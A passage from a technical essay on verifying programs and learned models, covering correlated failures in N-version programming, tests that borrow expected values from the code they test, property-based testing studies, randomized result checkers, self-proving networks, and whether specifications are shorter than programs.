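where E is the average over inputs and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies. The independent figure is right only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 1% of inputs are tricky, that a version fails on each of these with probability 0.1, and that nobody fails on the rest. Each version still fails once in 1,000 inputs on average, but two versions now fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than independence would suggest.

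In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven people wrote the same program from common requirements. According to a summary by the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version then went through a million automated tests, and many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem. In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described the versions as individually extremely reliable, although the number of inputs on which more than one failed was substantially higher than expected.

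A second version is still useful despite this result, because if two versions disagree, at least one is wrong. But their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than you would expect from the number of versions, even if their authors never spoke to each other. Agreement between a program and its test is weaker still when one author writes both.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have begun to experiment with generating many from one specification. These versions may not be independent, particularly if they come from the same model.

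### Tests that call the code they test

A test can repeat a program's mistakes without copying its code if it calls the program to get the expected value. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) measured this effect in an air traffic control simulator where AI coding agents had written both the code under study and its property-based tests.

The clearest case concerns a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that a waiting aircraft flies over a fixed point. Its width should be twice the aircraft's turning radius, and one test checked this to within 6%. To check whether the tests detected errors, Canedo used mutants, which are copies of the code with deliberate changes. One mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots. The turning radius depends on the square of the speed, so the pattern became (200/230)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.76 times as wide, a reduction of 24%. The test still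 passed because it calculated the expected width from the simulated aircraft's speed and the simulator's own turning-radius function, so the expected width also shrank by 24%. More random inputs would not have exposed the error, because it changed both widths by the same proportion for every input.

Canedo then took the expected values from published flight procedures and left the simulator unchanged. The holding-pattern tests now detected 21 of 46 mutants instead of 12, and eight of the nine additional detections came from no longer using the aircraft's actual speed. In the opposite experiment, a sound test for another part of the simulator stopped detecting 4 of 19 mutants when Canedo changed it to take its expected value from the code. Canedo also tried a reference implementation for that part, and it detected exactly the same mutants as the properties with fixed values, so a separate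 implementation was as good a source of expected values there as constants.

Of 366 mutants across four parts of the simulator, the property-based tests caught only three that the project's ordinary tests missed, while the ordinary tests caught 64 that the property-based tests missed. Expected values borrowed from the code explain only part of this gap. They account for nine of the 32 holding-pattern mutants that the properties originally missed, and 15 of the 32 were in functions that the property-based tests never called. The study also covers only one system by one author. It varied the source of the expected values but not who wrote the tests, so it can't show whether models make this mistake more often than people do.

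### How programmers use properties

Programmers often test a program by comparing it with another implementation, and they mostly do so on purpose. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 interviews at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses property-based tests heavily. Comparison with a reference implementation came up in 17 interviews, more than any other kind of property. Round trips, such as encoding a value and decoding it again, came up in 11. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) classified a random sample of 367 Python tests and found that 30% compared the program with a trusted implementation, more than any other category.

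Neither study has a category for tests that accidentally copy the code, so Mayer's "frequently" remains his impression. The interviews do confirm that properties are hard to find. In 16 of the 30, developers said writing specifications slowed them down, and one maintainer thought the most common way to fail was not knowing what to test. Developers got around this by using property-based tests where a complicated program had a simple description or somebody had already written a reference implementation, and ordinary tests elsewhere.

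Developers in a third of the interviews mentioned bugs that other methods had not found. Some also discovered that the property was wrong and the code was right, as Hughes did with his insertions. That partly answers his worry about copied misconceptions, since writing an assumption down and testing it can show that it is wrong. But the people interviewed were mostly experienced and enthusiastic, and the interviewers do research on property-based testing. Developers in only seven interviews mentioned planting bugs to check whether the tests would detect them, and developers in 11 admitted giving less thought than they should to how effective their tests were.

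In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) ran the test suites of 40 projects on mutants. They found that an average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as an average unit test, which checks chosen examples. Property-based tests found 76% of the mutants they detected within the first 20 random inputs. Unit tests still detected more mutants in total because the projects had so many more of them. Canedo reports from the full paper that, of the 1,610 mutants detected by at least one test, unit tests detected 1,365 and property-based tests detected 467. Only about 15% were detected by both, so in these projects, unlike in Canedo's simulator, each kind of test caught many mutants that the other missed.

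The most effective properties in that study were among the simplest. Tests that look for exceptions, check whether a collection contains an item or check the type of a result were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds. A programmer can catch many mistakes by checking simple properties like these, which don't come close to repeating the program, because an accidental mistake often breaks something basic. De Oliveira and colleagues illustrate this with an `add` function that wrongly subtracts whenever its first input exceeds 10,000. The commutative law is far from defining addition, but it is enough to expose this mistake, because the function returns 10,000 for 10,001 and 1 but 10,002 for 1 and 10,001.

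Language models can also look for the properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. It read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote tests for Hypothesis, and examined each failure before reporting a bug. To keep the agent from inventing requirements, its instructions allowed only properties with explicit support in the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code used it.

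The agent produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them, chosen at random from the 80% that an automatic grader scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers, but these figures are rough because the two often disagreed before discussing the cases. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score under a later grading scheme, 18 were valid. Each report cost about $5.56, or around $10 per valid bug. One of the bugs was in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution of non-negative values sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

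Here the property came from mathematics, so the faulty code didn't influence it. Other cases were less clear. The agent tested whether a function called `easter()` returned a Sunday and reported that, for the Julian calendar, it sometimes didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendars differ, but agreed it was confusing. Maaz and colleagues say the agent can't tell a bug from a deliberate departure from what names and documentation suggest, and they count this as a basic limit of the method.

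### Does the analogy hold for proofs?

Mayer was right that a specification can repeat the program, and a proof does not prevent this. It happened with the carry rule in the Dafny listing for the learned adder. If `BitAddition`, the listing's reference implementation, had copied the extracted loop instead of using Dafny's `+`, the verification would have succeeded whether or not the loop was correct. The expected value would have changed along with the error, which is another form of Canedo's holding pattern.

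A test has to run its reference implementation on every input it tries, so the implementation must be reasonably fast. A verifier reasons about the definition without running it, so the definition can be slow. A program that adds by counting up one step at a time would be too slow for testing a 64-bit adder, since a single sum could take more than 10<sup>19</sup> steps, but the two equations that describe this counting are a good specification for a proof. The choice between logically equivalent properties also matters less in a proof. Hughes's two properties of `union` needed very different numbers of tests to expose the same bug, but a proof of either one establishes the other for every input.

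Weak properties are less useful in a proof than in a test. Type checks and commutative laws work well in testing because careless mistakes tend to violate them. But proving that a program is commutative doesn't prove that it adds, since XOR is commutative too. A learned program's mistakes may also be less likely than a programmer's to violate weak properties. For example, nearly all the wrong answers from Charton's first networks were common divisors. Mayer's condition that the author must know exactly which properties make a program an adder is therefore stricter for a proof of addition than for a useful test.

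The accidental copying he describes should be rarer with Tegmark's method. A programmer who has just written a function has its algorithm in mind when writing the test. A learned program gets its algorithm from training, so a person who writes the specification before reading the extracted code has no algorithm to copy. But the person's idea of the task still determines both the specification and the training examples. For the learned adder, the training examples and the postcondition both cut off sums after ten bits, so there was no discrepancy for the proof to reveal.

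## Checking an answer without recomputing it

A test that compares a program with a reference implementation computes every answer twice. For some operations, a known property makes it possible to check an answer with less computation, even if the answer came from a neural network that nobody understands.

### A random vector for a matrix product

In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Computing the product from the definition takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications. Freivalds's check instead uses a random vector r, a column of n numbers that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r.

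If C is correct, then A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr, so a correct product always passes. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each time takes n<sup>2</sup> ordinary multiplications, for a total of 3n<sup>2</sup>. For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute AB directly.

A wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C, and let d<sub>ij</sub> be an entry of D that isn't zero. The product passes only if every row of Dr is zero, and row i is

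d<sub>i1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + … + d<sub>ij</sub>r<sub>j</sub> + … + d<sub>in</sub>r<sub>n</sub>

Suppose we have chosen every entry of r except r<sub>j</sub>. Changing r<sub>j</sub> from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d<sub>ij</sub>, so the sum can be zero for only one of the two values. The chance of picking that value is 1/2. With k independent vectors, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Twenty vectors bring this below one in a million, and for n = 1,000 they take only 60 million multiplications.

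In this example, the program has made one mistake, returning 51 instead of 50:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    AB = 19 22    C = 19 22
    3 4        7 8         43 50        43 51
```

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

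Two of the four vectors expose the mistake, so the chance of missing it is exactly 1/2. Choosing the entries of r from 0 to 99 instead would reduce the chance to 1/100. The tester has to choose r at random, after the program has returned C. A tester who always used (1, 0) would never find a mistake in the second column.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this kind of test into a general concept. A program checker for a function f receives a program P, an input x and a permitted probability of error β. It can run P on x and on other inputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

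- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts with a probability of at least 1 − β.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with a probability of at least 1 − β.

If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either.

A checker that computed f(x) itself would meet both conditions, so the definition also requires the checker to take less time than computing f, not counting the time spent running P. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) justifies a similar rule by noting that a tester faster than every correct program for f must be doing something other than computing f. The rule therefore prevents the accidental copying that worried Mayer, because a copy of the program would be too slow.

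A proof covers every input before anyone uses the program, whereas a checker certifies one output at a time without examining the program. A checker can therefore be used on a neural network without first extracting a program from it. It can also catch errors that a compiler or faulty hardware introduces after the proof. But when a checker rejects an output, the user learns only that something is wrong. A user who needs an answer immediately may be no better off, whereas a verified program would have given the right one.

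### The linearity test

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, looked for ways to tell whether a program is right on most inputs without having the right answers for comparison. Their best-known test concerns homomorphisms, which are functions from one group to another that satisfy

f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) for all u and v.

For example, tripling a number modulo 1,024 is a homomorphism. Each trial of the test chooses u and v at random, runs the program on u, v and u + v, and checks that the third output equals the sum of the first two modulo 1,024.

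A homomorphism passes every trial. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves that a function far from every homomorphism often fails. If f differs from each of them on at least a share δ of inputs, a trial fails with a probability of at least

min(δ/2, 1/6).

An even better bound holds for small δ, where δ is the share of inputs on which f differs from h, the homomorphism closest to it. The equation fails if f differs from h at exactly one of the three points. Any two of the points are independent, so the probability that f differs from h at u but agrees with it at v and u + v is at least δ − 2δ<sup>2</sup>. The same is true for each of the other two points, so a trial fails with probability at least 3δ − 6δ<sup>2</sup>.

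This bound falls to zero at δ = 1/2, so functions further from every homomorphism need another argument. Goldreich defines a new function whose value at u is the most common value of f(u + v) − f(v) over all v. If a trial of f fails with probability ρ below 1/6, the new function is a homomorphism and differs from f on at most a fraction 2ρ of inputs. Goldreich also cites a stronger result, that a trial fails with probability at least 2/9 whenever δ is 1/4 or more.

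### Testing a learned adder

To test a learned adder g on numbers modulo 1,024, we can treat the input pairs (x, y) as elements of a group, added component by component. Addition is a homomorphism on this group, because (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) + (y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>) = (x<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>1</sub>) + (x<sub>2</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>). Every function ax + by with fixed a and b is also a homomorphism. There are no others, because (x, y) is the sum of x copies of (1, 0) and y copies of (0, 1), so any homomorphism h satisfies h(x, y) = x·h(1, 0) + y·h(0, 1).

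If g differed from each of these functions on at least 1% of pairs, it would fail each trial with a probability of at least 0.5%. The probability of it passing 2,800 trials in a row would then be below one in a million. With the better bound, 500 trials are enough.

XOR satisfies the three familiar laws of addition but fails the linearity test. It returns 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0 for their sum (1, 1), where the equation requires 2. XOR fails a random trial with probability 1 − (5/8)<sup>9</sup>, or about 98.5%, because in each of the first nine columns, only 10 of the 16 combinations of input bits keep the carries on the two sides of the equation consistent.

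Passing the linearity test shows only that g is close to some function ax + by, so we still have to establish that a and b are both 1. Checking that g(1, 0) = 1 and g(0, 1) = 1 is not enough, because these may be among the few pairs on which g differs from ax + by. For example, suppose g returns 1 for those two pairs and 3x + 5y for all others. It passes both checks and almost certainly the linearity test, but it is wrong on 99.8% of pairs.

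It is safer to check differences at random points:

g(x + 1, y) − g(x, y) = 1

g(x, y + 1) − g(x, y) = 1

If g agrees with ax + by on all but a share ε of pairs, then both values in the first equation match ax + by with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and their difference is then a. So if ε is 1% and a is not 1, the check fails at least 98% of the time. The second equation tests b in the same way.

These equations closely resemble the second of the two that define addition, but testing them alone would not be enough. For example, a program could return x + y when x is below 512 and x + y + 7 otherwise. It would be wrong on half of all pairs, but it would violate the first difference equation only when x is 511 or 1,023, which is 0.2% of the time, and it would never violate the second. A linearity trial exposes the error about 62% of the time. Two equations can therefore define a function if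 they hold everywhere and still be poor random tests. The linearity equation is useful because a low failure rate guarantees that the program is close to a homomorphism.

Addition is only an illustration here. Each linearity trial requires three additions from the tester, who could more easily add x and y and compare the result with g(x, y). The method saves work for operations harder than addition, and Warmbrand lists several, including multiplication and modular exponentiation.

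For multiplication modulo R, the tester in Warmbrand's summary runs 1,152 ln(4/β) linearity trials and 32 ln(4/β) difference checks. It rejects the program if more than 1/144 of the trials or more than 1/4 of the checks fail. With probability at least 1 − β, it passes a program that is wrong on at most 1/864 of inputs and rejects one that is wrong on at least 1/16. It guarantees nothing for error rates between these bounds. If β is one in a million, it runs about 17,500 trials and 490 checks.

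Ordinary integer multiplication doesn't need the difference checks. These checks catch a consistent error, such as an extra 2x + 4y, which can satisfy the linearity equation because sums wrap around. Adding the same error repeatedly would eventually have to give 0, as adding 1,024 copies of any number does modulo 1,024. When integers don't wrap around, only an error of 0 can do this.

### Correcting a program that is mostly right

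A program that passes may still be wrong on the one input somebody needs. Self-correction solves this problem by running the program only on random inputs. To find x + y with the learned adder, choose random numbers r and s and compute

g(x + r, y + s) − g(r, s).

For example, suppose g wrongly returns 4 for 7 + 3. With r = 500 and s = 200, the formula gives g(507, 203) − g(500, 200) = 710 − 700 = 10.

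Each of the two pairs is uniformly random, whatever x and y are. If g is wrong on a fraction ε of pairs, the difference is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely. If g is wrong on 5% of pairs, each result is right at least 90% of the time, and the chance that most of 25 results are wrong is below one in five million.

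This works for every x and y as long as g is wrong on less than a quarter of all pairs, no matter which ones. Voting between independently written programs has no such guarantee, because they may all fail on the same difficult input. Self-correction replaces a difficult input with random ones, most of which the program gets right.

Self-correction cannot fix a program that has learned the wrong operation. If the program g returns 3x + 5y on most pairs (x, y), self-correction turns it into a program that returns 3x + 5y on every pair with high probability.

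Correcting a product can also take many runs of the program. Warmbrand's version splits both numbers at random, x into x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and y into y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>, and adds the four products of their parts. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4. Reducing the risk of error to one in a million takes 166 repetitions, so a single multiplication requires 664 runs.

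### Networks that prove their answers

A program can make checking easier by returning a certificate with its answer. For the greatest common divisor of a and b, the certificate is a pair of integers s and t, known as Bézout coefficients. To check that a positive number d is the GCD, it is enough to check that d divides both a and b and that

sa + tb = d.

The first check shows that d is a common divisor. Any common divisor of a and b also divides sa and tb, so it divides their sum, d, and cannot be larger than d. The coefficients s and t therefore let a checker verify the clause "no number greater than d divides both" without a search.

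For 212 and 159, the GCD is 53 and the coefficients are 1 and −1, since 212 − 159 = 53. An answer of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 divides both numbers, but no integers s and t satisfy 212s + 159t = 1, because the left side is always a multiple of 53. The certificate therefore catches the typical mistake of Charton's networks, which was to return a common divisor that was too small.

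In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to prove that their answers are right. They call a model self-proving if a fixed verification algorithm usually accepts its proof. The verifier must accept every right answer that comes with a suitable proof, and must reject every wrong answer with high probability, whatever proof it receives. The second requirement, called soundness, must hold even against an opponent who has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works.

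A model's verifiability is the share of random inputs for which it gives an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a model with verifiability v answers at least a share v − s of inputs correctly. For the GCD verifier, s is 0, because no coefficients can make a wrong answer pass.

The networks had 6.3 million parameters and received pairs of numbers up to 10,000, written in base 210. Amit and colleagues tested each on 1,000 new pairs:

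| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and coefficients | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, coefficients and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Producing a valid proof was harder than getting the answer right. The second network found the GCD for 98.8% of pairs but valid coefficients for only 60.3%, so a user who accepted only verified answers would discard many correct ones. During reinforcement learning, the network generated answers and coefficients and learned from those the verifier accepted. This training took more than a month on one graphics processor.

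Training worked best when the examples included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds a GCD by repeated division. The networks also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples showed, so they were not just completing the algorithm within that number of steps. However, Euclid's algorithm had supplied the coefficients in the training data, so this experiment did not require a network to discover anything.

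The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, whereas Euclid's algorithm needs up to 18 divisions for numbers of this size. Proving a GCD program correct takes even more work. *GCD* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof of the extended Euclidean program in Go's standard library. The researchers had to fix the code, supply loop invariants and prove eight lemmas, most of them about products of variables, which automated solvers handle poorly. Their proof covers every allowed input of that program, whereas the Bézout check can be used with any program but verifies only one answer at a time.

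Producing proofs can slightly reduce a model's accuracy. To address this, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. Amit and colleagues say their reinforcement learning method has been widely adopted for large language models under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

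### When nobody has a cheap check

Many answers have no known certificate that is quick to check. For example, we can quickly confirm that a route visits every city on a list and add up its length, but we know of no quick way, in general, to confirm that no shorter route exists.

Interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks a prover a series of questions, are more general. Amit and colleagues note that they exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computing to answer the questions. Other protocols keep the prover's work manageable by starting from a circuit that computes the function. They can show that a learned model returned the same value as the circuit, but only if someone already has the circuit.

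According to a research grant summary on Grantome, designing a checker is only as difficult as designing an algorithm for the problem. This is more encouraging for arithmetic than for tasks such as recognising a cat, where an algorithm is hard to design.

People devised the checks for matrix products, sums and GCDs from known properties of these operations, without needing to know how to compute the answers efficiently, or at all. For example, a person can understand why Bézout coefficients prove that 53 is the GCD without knowing Euclid's algorithm. But somebody still had to prove that the GCD check rejects every wrong answer, and that proof depends on a definition of the GCD.

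*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies trained verifiers instead. Training a verifier saves people from designing the check, but they then have to establish that it is sound. Soundness is also uncertain when a person does the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which people often fail to do.

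## Are specifications shorter than programs?

Whether people prove a program correct or check its answers one at a time, somebody has to write a specification of what counts as correct, and other people have to read it and agree with it. This is much easier when the specification is short. Mayer expected specifications to be much shorter than programs on average, but he gave no measurements.

### What "shorter" means

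A specification can be longer than the program it describes. In Dafny, the absolute value function takes one line, and its two postconditions take two. A programmer could shorten the specification to `ensures y == if x >= 0 then x else -x`, but this only restates the program.

To compare them fairly, we fix one language that can express both specifications and programs. Let S(f) be the length in bits of the shortest complete specification of a function f, and P(f) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another general-purpose language changes these lengths by at most a constant, because a text in the new language can begin by defining the old one. But for functions as simple as addition, that constant can be larger than the lengths themselves.

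We also have to decide whether shared definitions count toward length. With Dafny's `+`, the ten-bit adder has a one-line specification on ordinary numbers, `r == (x + y) % 1024`. Comparing this line with eight lines of Python that add bit by bit would be unfair, because a program that may use `+` also needs only one line.

### A program can be a specification

Any program p can serve as a specification, namely that the output must equal whatever p returns for the same input. It follows that

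S(f) ≤ P(f) + c,

where c is the length of a definition of what it means to run a program. The language has to be able to quote programs, meaning that it can treat a program's text as data and describe what happens when it runs. Since c is the same for every f, no function needs a specification much longer than its program.

Verifying p against itself would be pointless, but p can be a good specification for a second, faster program. The team behind the operating-system kernel seL4 took this approach with the fastpath, an optimised route for messages between programs. The fastpath has no abstract specification of its own. Instead, the team proved that it behaves exactly like the kernel's ordinary message route, which they regard as the natural requirement for an optimisation (Klein et al., 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

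### Specifications far shorter than any program

In the other direction, the gap has no such limit. The standard example is a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined in the 1970s and called Omega:

Ω = Σ 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, summed over all programs p that eventually stop.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum below 1. Omega is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips eventually stops.

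"The first n binary digits of Ω" completely specifies a string of n bits. Only n varies, and writing it takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits. Specifying the first million digits therefore takes 20 bits plus the fixed definition of Ω.

A program that prints these digits needs about n bits. Given such a program, we can run all possible programs side by side and add 2<sup>−|p|</sup> to a running total whenever a program p stops. We wait until the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits of Omega. Less than 2<sup>−n</sup> is then missing from the full sum, so no program of n bits or fewer can stop later. We therefore know every output that a program of at most n bits can produce, and we can print a string that isn't among them. This procedure consists of the program for the digits plus a fixed set of instructions, and it must be longer than n bits because no shorter program prints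 that string. The program for the digits must therefore have at least n bits, minus a constant.

A fixed definition and 20 bits specify something that takes a program of about a million bits to produce. Such a program exists, since it could contain the digits, but nobody knows how to find the digits.

### Most functions have no short description

Mayer's claim was about the average, which depends on which functions we average over. There are 1,024<sup>1,048,576</sup> = 2<sup>10,485,760</sup> functions from pairs of ten-bit numbers to ten-bit numbers. There are fewer than 2<sup>m</sup> texts shorter than m bits, and each complete specification or program describes only one function. So in any language, fewer than one in a million of these functions can have a description shorter than 10,485,740 bits.

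A program never needs much more than that, because it can store all 1,048,576 outputs in a table, at ten bits each (about 1.3 megabytes in total), and look up the answer. Averaged over all these functions, S(f) is more than 10,485,758 bits, and P(f) is at most 10,485,760 bits plus a constant for the lookup code. On average, specifications are therefore shorter than programs by at most a constant, and Mayer's claim is false if every function counts equally.

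The functions people want are very unusual by this standard. The extracted adder fits into fewer than 200 characters, or about 1,500 bits. Mayer presumably meant functions like this one. We can't use counting arguments to determine whether their specifications are shorter than their programs, so we have to look at examples.

### Why fast programs are longer

Mayer's reason, that a program must also specify a process, is weaker than it seems if running time doesn't matter. If a computer can check whether a proposed output meets the specification, and every input has an acceptable output, then a program can try all possible outputs until one passes. The code for this search is the same for every task, so the program is longer than the checkable specification by at most a constant. This bound doesn't apply to Omega's digits, because no short program can check them.

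For everyday functions, programs are much longer than their specifications mainly because they need to be fast. Sorting 20 different numbers by trying every order could take 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> attempts, so people write longer programs that sort them in microseconds. Likewise, the definition of a matrix product fits on one line, whereas Strassen's faster method takes 11 lines for 2 × 2 matrices alone. The specification stays the same when somebody finds a faster algorithm, so Mayer's claim seems most plausible for carefully optimised code.

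### The adder's 113 lines

The program that Michaud and colleagues extracted has 11 lines of Python, and their Dafny listing has 113. They divide roughly as follows, although a few lines could go in more than one category:

| Purpose | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification, including the reference implementation and its conversion functions | 42 |
| Program, including its helper functions | 36 |
| Proof: loop invariants, assertions and statements about helper functions | 18 |
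| Blank | 17 |

The specification is longer than the Dafny program and almost four times as long as the Python. Only one of its 42 lines, `var c: bv10 := a + b;`, adds the two input numbers. Most of the others convert lists of bits to bit vectors and back.

A shorter specification would convert in one direction only. This function gives the number that a list of bits represents, with the units bit first:

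```
function Value(bits: seq<bool>): nat {
  if |bits| == 0 then 0
  else (if bits[0] then 1 else 0) + 2 * Value(bits[1..])
}
```

Two postconditions would then be enough, one requiring the output r to have ten bits and the other requiring `Value(r) == (Value(s) + Value(t)) % 1024`. They are complete because no two ten-bit lists have the same value. With a precondition on the inputs, the specification would take seven lines instead of 42. But `Value` calls itself, and automated solvers often need help with recursive definitions, so the proof would probably get longer.

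Both versions are short because `+` is built in. Defining addition on whole numbers would add only about three lines, since two equations are enough, but a solver needs more than a definition. Solvers such as Z3, Dafny's default, usually expand bit-vector addition into logic gates that pass a carry from each column to the next. The solver therefore contains the school method of addition, even though the specification doesn't. This is a reasonable place for it, because many other people rely on the same solver and would notice if it added incorrectly.

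### Sorting and left-padding

Sorting fits Mayer's expectation well. In Dafny, a complete specification for sorting a list of numbers s takes two lines:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs, and Dafny has multisets built in. A simple sorting program takes perhaps ten lines, and the sorting routines in standard libraries take hundreds.

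Left-padding is a counterexample. The function adds a character to the left of a text until the text reaches a given length, so padding "foo" to length 5 with exclamation marks gives "!!foo". If the text is already long enough, it stays the same. Wayne, in *Let's Prove Leftpad*, describes a collection of 22 proofs of this function in 20 verification systems. He found it a good exercise because it has "a simple implementation and a complex spec". The specification has three parts:

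- The output is as long as the input text or the requested length, whichever is greater.
- Everything before the original text is padding.
- The output ends with the original text.

Wayne prints the Dafny and Lean versions in full, so it is possible to count their lines:

| Language | Specification | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Lean | 6 | 2 | About 6 |

The Dafny count leaves out four lines that define the maximum of two numbers, which both the specification and the program use. For the same function, the specification is less than a third as long as the program in Dafny and three times as long in Lean. The Dafny program adds the padding in a loop, one character at a time. The Lean program uses library functions to make a list of padding characters and join it to the text in a single expression.

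Wayne points out that libraries also affect proof length. In rntz (2018), *verified left-pad in agda*, the program is again one line, but general lemmas about arithmetic must come before the proof.

The one-line program is plain enough to serve as its own specification. *hillel verifier rodeo I leftpad* (2018), a post about the verifier Liquid Haskell, first uses it that way and notes that this leaves nothing to prove, then turns to properties like Wayne's. The shortest specification of left-padding may well be the program itself. People might still prefer the three properties, even if they take more lines, because a reader can check each one separately against what a user wants.

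### An operating-system kernel

These examples are all tiny. The kernel seL4 is a much larger program with a complete set of published sizes, from the time when the team finished the first full proof in 2009:

| Part | Language | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Isabelle | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | Isabelle | 13,000 |
| Kernel | C | 8,700 |
| The same kernel, translated for the proof | Isabelle | 15,000 |
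| Proofs connecting the three levels | Isabelle | 165,000 |

The abstract specification has 56% as many lines as the C code, but only a third as many as the version of that code in Isabelle, the proof assistant the team used. It is shorter than the kernel by either count, though hardly "much shorter" in the way the specification of sorting is.

The executable specification sits between the abstract specification and the C code. The team generated it from a Haskell prototype, and according to Klein and colleagues, it contains all the data structures and implementation details they expected in the final C. It has more lines than the C code. The abstract specification describes the effect of each operation but leaves out how the kernel achieves it. Mayer expected this omission to save space.

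The abstract specification also left some behaviour open. To prove later that the kernel keeps information confidential, the team had to change the specification so that it allowed only one outcome in each situation. Making this change and updating the proofs took 18.5 person-months, compared with four for writing the original abstract specification and about 26 for developing the whole kernel.

Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared the sizes of specification and code for each operation that seL4 offers to other programs. Operations with more code tended to have longer specifications, and the correlation was strong. The team also used the manual to calculate function points, a standard measure of how much a piece of software does for its users, but neither size was significantly related to them. A correlation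 within one system doesn't show how long specifications are relative to code in other systems. Wilson (2013), in a review with the same title, looked forward to seeing the study repeated on other systems.

Specification length has a large effect on proof length. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so doubling the length of a statement would make its proof about four times as long. The result is based on 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

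The blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) warns that a ratio of two sizes is meaningful only if one grows in proportion to the other, and that proofs don't grow in proportion to specifications. The seL4 proofs have about 34 lines for each line of abstract specification, while the adder's proof has less than half a line. Neither ratio would be a sensible estimate for the next project, even with the same language and solver.

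All these comparisons also have a selection effect, because researchers can measure a formal specification only where somebody has managed to write one. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that systems like seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert, which lend themselves to specification, are "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". For most other software, developers have prose documents and slides.

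### Is a sufficiently detailed specification code?

Many programmers would dispute Mayer's claim. An old joke among them, best known from a comic strip, is that a specification precise enough to generate a program is called code. Coding agents have made this a practical question. *All You Need is Specs?* (January 2026) announced whenwords, a library of five functions that turn times into phrases like "3 hours ago". The library consists of a written specification and tests, with no code. Users ask an agent to write the code in the language they need, and the library's author had tried this with seven languages and with Excel formulas.

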